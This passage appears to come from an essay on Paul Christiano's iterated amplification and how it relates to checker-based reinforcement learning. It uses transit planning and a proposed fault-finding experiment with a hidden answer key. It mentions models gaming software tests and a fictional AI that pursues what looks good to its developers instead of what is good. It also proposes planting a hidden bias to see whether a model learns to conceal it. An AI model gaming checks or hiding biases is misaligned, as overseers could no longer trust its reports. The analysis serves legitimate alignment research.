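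Iterated amplification tries to avoid this by having the overseer split the question instead of judging finished reports. A person who can't tell whether a whole proposal is sound may still notice that its construction budget leaves out the tunnels. This could lower the approval rate for unsound answers enough to make extra copies worthwhile. But the overseer has to know how to divide the problem, which is difficult. The studies of assisted people described earlier also found gains on some kinds of question and none on others. Checker-based training doesn't help settle whether splitting works, because it needs no overseer.

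Skill at checkable tasks might still carry over to other tasks. Ord is doubtful, because reinforcement learning has a poor record of transferring skills. DeepMind used a single method to learn about fifty Atari games, but had to train a separate agent for each one. Language models transfer skills much better, which Ord counts among their great successes. He suspects a return to reinforcement learning could make progress narrower again. If he is right, a model could become extremely good at competition mathematics without becoming a better assistant to a transit planner.

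### Whether alignment survives each round

Christiano writes in his post that amplifying a model by using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment, but that amplifying it by having it "think longer" might.

A transit example shows the problem with search. Suppose a model proposes bus routes based mostly on what passengers need. Developers amplify it with a search that tries thousands of plans and picks the one with the most boardings per dollar. A direct route carries 10,000 passengers a day, who each board once. If the planner cuts the route into three, passengers have to change twice. A fifth of them give up, but the remaining 8,000 board three times each, for 24,000 boardings. If the running cost stays the same, the score more than doubles even though the service is worse.

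A wide enough search will find this plan even if the model would never have suggested it. Distillation then teaches the model to suggest such plans immediately, and the next search starts from there. Because the search selects only for boardings, the original model's concern for passengers doesn't affect which plan wins.

Suppose developers instead let the model think for longer. It drafts a plan, considers who would be worse off, notices the two changes of bus and revises the plan. The model judges for itself what counts as an improvement, so there is no outside score to exploit. If its judgment includes concern for passengers, more thinking gives it more chances to act on that concern. Christiano therefore thinks longer thinking may make a model both smarter and more aligned.

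His argument requires a starting policy that is already close enough to being aligned, one that "wants" to be aligned in some sense. If the model mainly wanted to please the mayor, longer thinking would make it better at doing so. Factual mistakes could also survive, since a model that reviews its own plan with the same false belief may only become more confident in it.

Reasoning models think for longer, but RLVR trains that thinking with a fixed score. This brings back the problem Christiano saw in tree search, so the models are not a successful trial of his idea. When models learned to trick software tests, the reward favoured the trick whether or not a well-meaning programmer would have approved. This is a reason to worry about training against a flawed score, but it doesn't show whether longer thinking preserves alignment when no such score is involved.

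Distillation could also do damage. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that an arbitrary supervised learning step isn't safe, and called making it safe the hardest part of the approach. A network might give the same answers as the amplified system to every training question and still behave differently on new ones. The replies cited research on adversarial training (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, then training on them), verification and transparency. The commenter doubted that a model restricted in these ways could match the strongest unrestricted ones.

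Small risks also add up over many rounds. If each round had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing lasting damage, a loop of 1,000 rounds would finish undamaged only about 37% of the time. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would almost never finish undamaged. A long loop therefore needs either later rounds that repair earlier damage or a way for developers to detect the damage and return to an earlier round.

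The *AI 2027* scenario shows how alignment could fail while the loop otherwise succeeds. Its fictional Agent-3 becomes superhuman at programming through iterated distillation and amplification. The safety team then finds that Agent-3 is trying to do what looks good to the company instead of what is good, although it isn't plotting against anyone. The scenario isn't evidence, but it illustrates why rising ability over many rounds doesn't establish the alignment claim.

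### What it would cost

The 2018 experiments roughly doubled the computation per question, but their overseer was a short program, so they provide little information about the cost of human judgment. Checker-based loops provide even less, because comparing an answer with a key costs almost nothing, while a person who splits questions about transit systems needs a salary. Ord adds that each round might take too long, the loop might need too many rounds, or engineers might spend years overcoming the obstacles.

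The commenter who worried about distillation also tried to estimate how much time making distillation safe would add. If OpenAI could build an artificial general intelligence in X years by any means available, how long would it take to build an aligned one by iterated amplification, using only supervised learning that people could trust?

| Time needed, at most | Commenter's probability |
|---|---|
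| 1.1 times as long | 3% |
| 2 times | 5% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 60% |

That leaves a 40% chance that it would take more than a hundred times as long or never succeed. The commenter reasoned that developers free to use any learning method will probably get much better results than those limited to methods people can trust. The commenter made these guesses long before reasoning models existed and admitted to no strong evidence either way. The guesses are also based on a narrow version of the method, so other versions might do better.

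The success of checker-based training may make the cost claim harder to meet. Iterated amplification has to compete with developers' other options, and RLVR is a cheap and effective one for mathematics and programming. This competition matters less on tasks where RLVR doesn't help. On those tasks, overseers with copies of the model would have to outperform simpler uses of human feedback at the same cost.

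### Whether success without an overseer counts against it

Models trained with a checker became good at hard problems without a human splitting the problems for them. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that models trained on automatically verifiable rewards spontaneously learn to break problem solving into intermediate calculations. If models learn to do this themselves, an overseer who does it for them may seem unnecessary.

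Iterated amplification was meant for tasks without a checker, however, and its inventors never claimed that other tasks needed a human. The 2018 paper gives reason to expect that models that split problems in their own way will succeed where a checker exists. The splitting Karpathy describes also only helps the model reach an answer, whereas the overseer's splitting helps define what a good answer is.

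A more troubling argument is that AI companies' heavy use of RLVR might be a sign that amplification alone doesn't improve models very much. Their models have been trained on an enormous share of human writing and can reason at length. If such a model could keep improving by thinking and then learning from its own conclusions, the companies would hardly need answer keys.

There are at least three reasons why it might not. Current language models may reason too poorly for their conclusions to be worth learning from, in which case better models could solve the problem. Human reasoning may not divide into parts well enough, so that even an ideal tree of people would fall short. Or reasoning of any kind may be limited by a lack of evidence. No number of careful thinkers can forecast the weather a year ahead from today's measurements, because small measurement errors grow until the forecast is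 useless. A planner who wants to know how many people use a bus stop will learn more by counting them than by having a thousand copies of a model reason about it.

The lack of evidence is a serious limit, but iterated amplification can partly accommodate it. In the 2018 experiments, the overseer could look up facts, and a real overseer could send someone to count passengers. This helps only if the facts are available, and for many long-term questions they aren't. The companies also have a simpler reason to prefer answer keys. Where a key exists, it is cheaper and more reliable than an overseer, so they would use it even if iterated amplification worked well elsewhere. RLVR also depends partly on the kind of learning iterated amplification calls for, since a model that needed a long search to solve a problem learns to solve similar ones more quickly.

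If supporters of iterated amplification reply that it was meant for other tasks, so successes with a checker don't count against the coordination claim, they can't use those successes as evidence for the claim either. They can cite AlphaGo Zero only for what it tested, which is mostly the tracking claim.

Transfer would be a greater threat to the proposal. If models trained only on mathematics and code gave excellent advice on transit systems, developers would have little reason to use overseers. But someone would first have to check that the advice was excellent, which is the problem iterated amplification was designed to solve.

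### A test with the checker withheld

Christiano and colleagues left it to future work to test whether their method can be "usefully applied to complex real-world tasks". Testing it directly on such tasks is difficult because nobody can grade the results. Researchers can instead choose tasks that have a checker and hide the checker from the training loop. The 2018 experiments did this with a program as the overseer. A better test would use human overseers and messier questions.

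Finding a fault in a large program would be a suitable task. Researchers insert one fault into each of several thousand programs and record where it is. An overseer has twenty minutes per program, too little time to read all the code. Copies of the model X can read parts of it and answer questions such as what a function does or whether two functions expect dates in the same format. The overseer then names the function they think is faulty, and X trains to give that answer directly. The researchers use their record only to grade the results.

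The checker could still influence the loop indirectly. Most current models have had extensive training with software tests, so X should be a model without that training. Researchers also have to decide beforehand how many rounds to run and which settings to use, because stopping when accuracy on the hidden record was highest would use the record to guide the training.

The test needs several groups, all starting from the same model.

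| Group | What X trains on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Answers from people helped by the current X | The method under test |
| Unaided | Answers from people working alone for the same total time | To show whether X's help adds anything |
| Fixed help | Answers from people helped by the original X in every round | To show whether repeating the loop adds anything |
| Checker | X's own attempts that match the hidden record | To show how much X can learn from a reliable signal |
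| Faulty instructions | As in the amplified group, but the overseers' manual contains a mistake | To show whether the loop corrects errors |

Suppose X ends up naming the right function 40% of the time in the unaided group, 48% with fixed help, 58% in the amplified group and 70% in the checker group. One can then calculate how much of the benefit of a checker each method provides without using one:

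(58 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 60% for the amplified group, and

(48 − 40) / (70 − 40) ≈ 27% for fixed help.

In this invented result, a little under half of the gain comes from giving people any help, and the rest comes from improving that help each round. Researchers would need several training runs per group to be sure such differences weren't due to chance.

After every round, they should also record X's true accuracy, measured against the hidden record, and how often X agrees with the answers it learns from. On a real task without a checker, developers would see only the agreement. If agreement and accuracy rose and fell together in the test, developers would have some reason to rely on agreement elsewhere. If agreement kept rising while accuracy fell, they would know that rising agreement doesn't guarantee that a loop is working.

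The mistake in the manual should be one that intelligent people might accept, such as a rule that a function can't be faulty if it passes its own tests. It would be worth trying two versions, one where the mistake leads to contradictions that an attentive overseer could notice (for instance, all the evidence points to a function that the rule excludes) and one where it doesn't. Another group could receive the same number of wrong answers scattered at random, to separate the effect of a repeated mistake from that of ordinary carelessness.

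The possible results bear on different claims:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The checker group doesn't improve | X or the tasks are unsuitable, so the test is uninformative |
| The amplified group is no better than the unaided group | Evidence against the coordination claim for these tasks |
| The amplified group beats both the unaided and fixed-help groups | Support for the coordination and tracking claims |
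| The amplified group only equals the fixed-help group | Copies help, but repeating the loop adds nothing |
| The amplified group's accuracy falls while agreement stays high | Evidence against the stability claim |
| Overseers notice the planted mistake, and X recovers from it | Support for the stability claim |
| The mistake spreads to questions it didn't originally affect | Evidence against the stability claim |

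If the amplified group only matched the fixed-help group, researchers would have to find out why. X might have failed to learn from the overseers' answers, which would count against the tracking claim. Or X might have improved without making the overseers any better, which would mean coordination failed in the later rounds.

The test could also record the hours of human work and the computation used per percentage point of accuracy. Comparing the amplified group with the checker group would be unfair, since real tasks have no checker. The relevant comparison is with other uses of the same people, such as having them choose between two answers from X.

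Alignment is harder to test. Researchers could first train X to protect a particular programmer by never blaming that person's code, then track whether this bias shrinks or grows. If overseers who consult several copies notice that one name never comes up, the bias should shrink from round to round, which would give the alignment claim some support. If the bias grows, or X learns to hide it behind plausible reasons, that would be evidence against the claim. But a bias that arose during training might be much harder to find than one the researchers planted, because they wouldn't already know where to look.

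Even if the test succeeded completely, its tasks would differ from the ones the proposal is for. Tasks with a hidden checker usually have one right answer and may be easier than most to divide. The overseers in the test would also understand most of X's output, whereas the proposal eventually requires people to supervise a model far more capable than they are. Researchers could make the test harder by using overseers who know little about programming, but knowing less than X about programming isn't the same as being less intelligent.

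Forecasts could bring the test closer to the real case. Overseers and copies of X could predict how many passengers a new bus line will carry in its first year, and researchers could grade the predictions when the year is over. The answers couldn't leak into training because nobody would have them yet. This would still test only the factual side of planning, and not whether X had learned the right value judgments, because no later measurement settles those.
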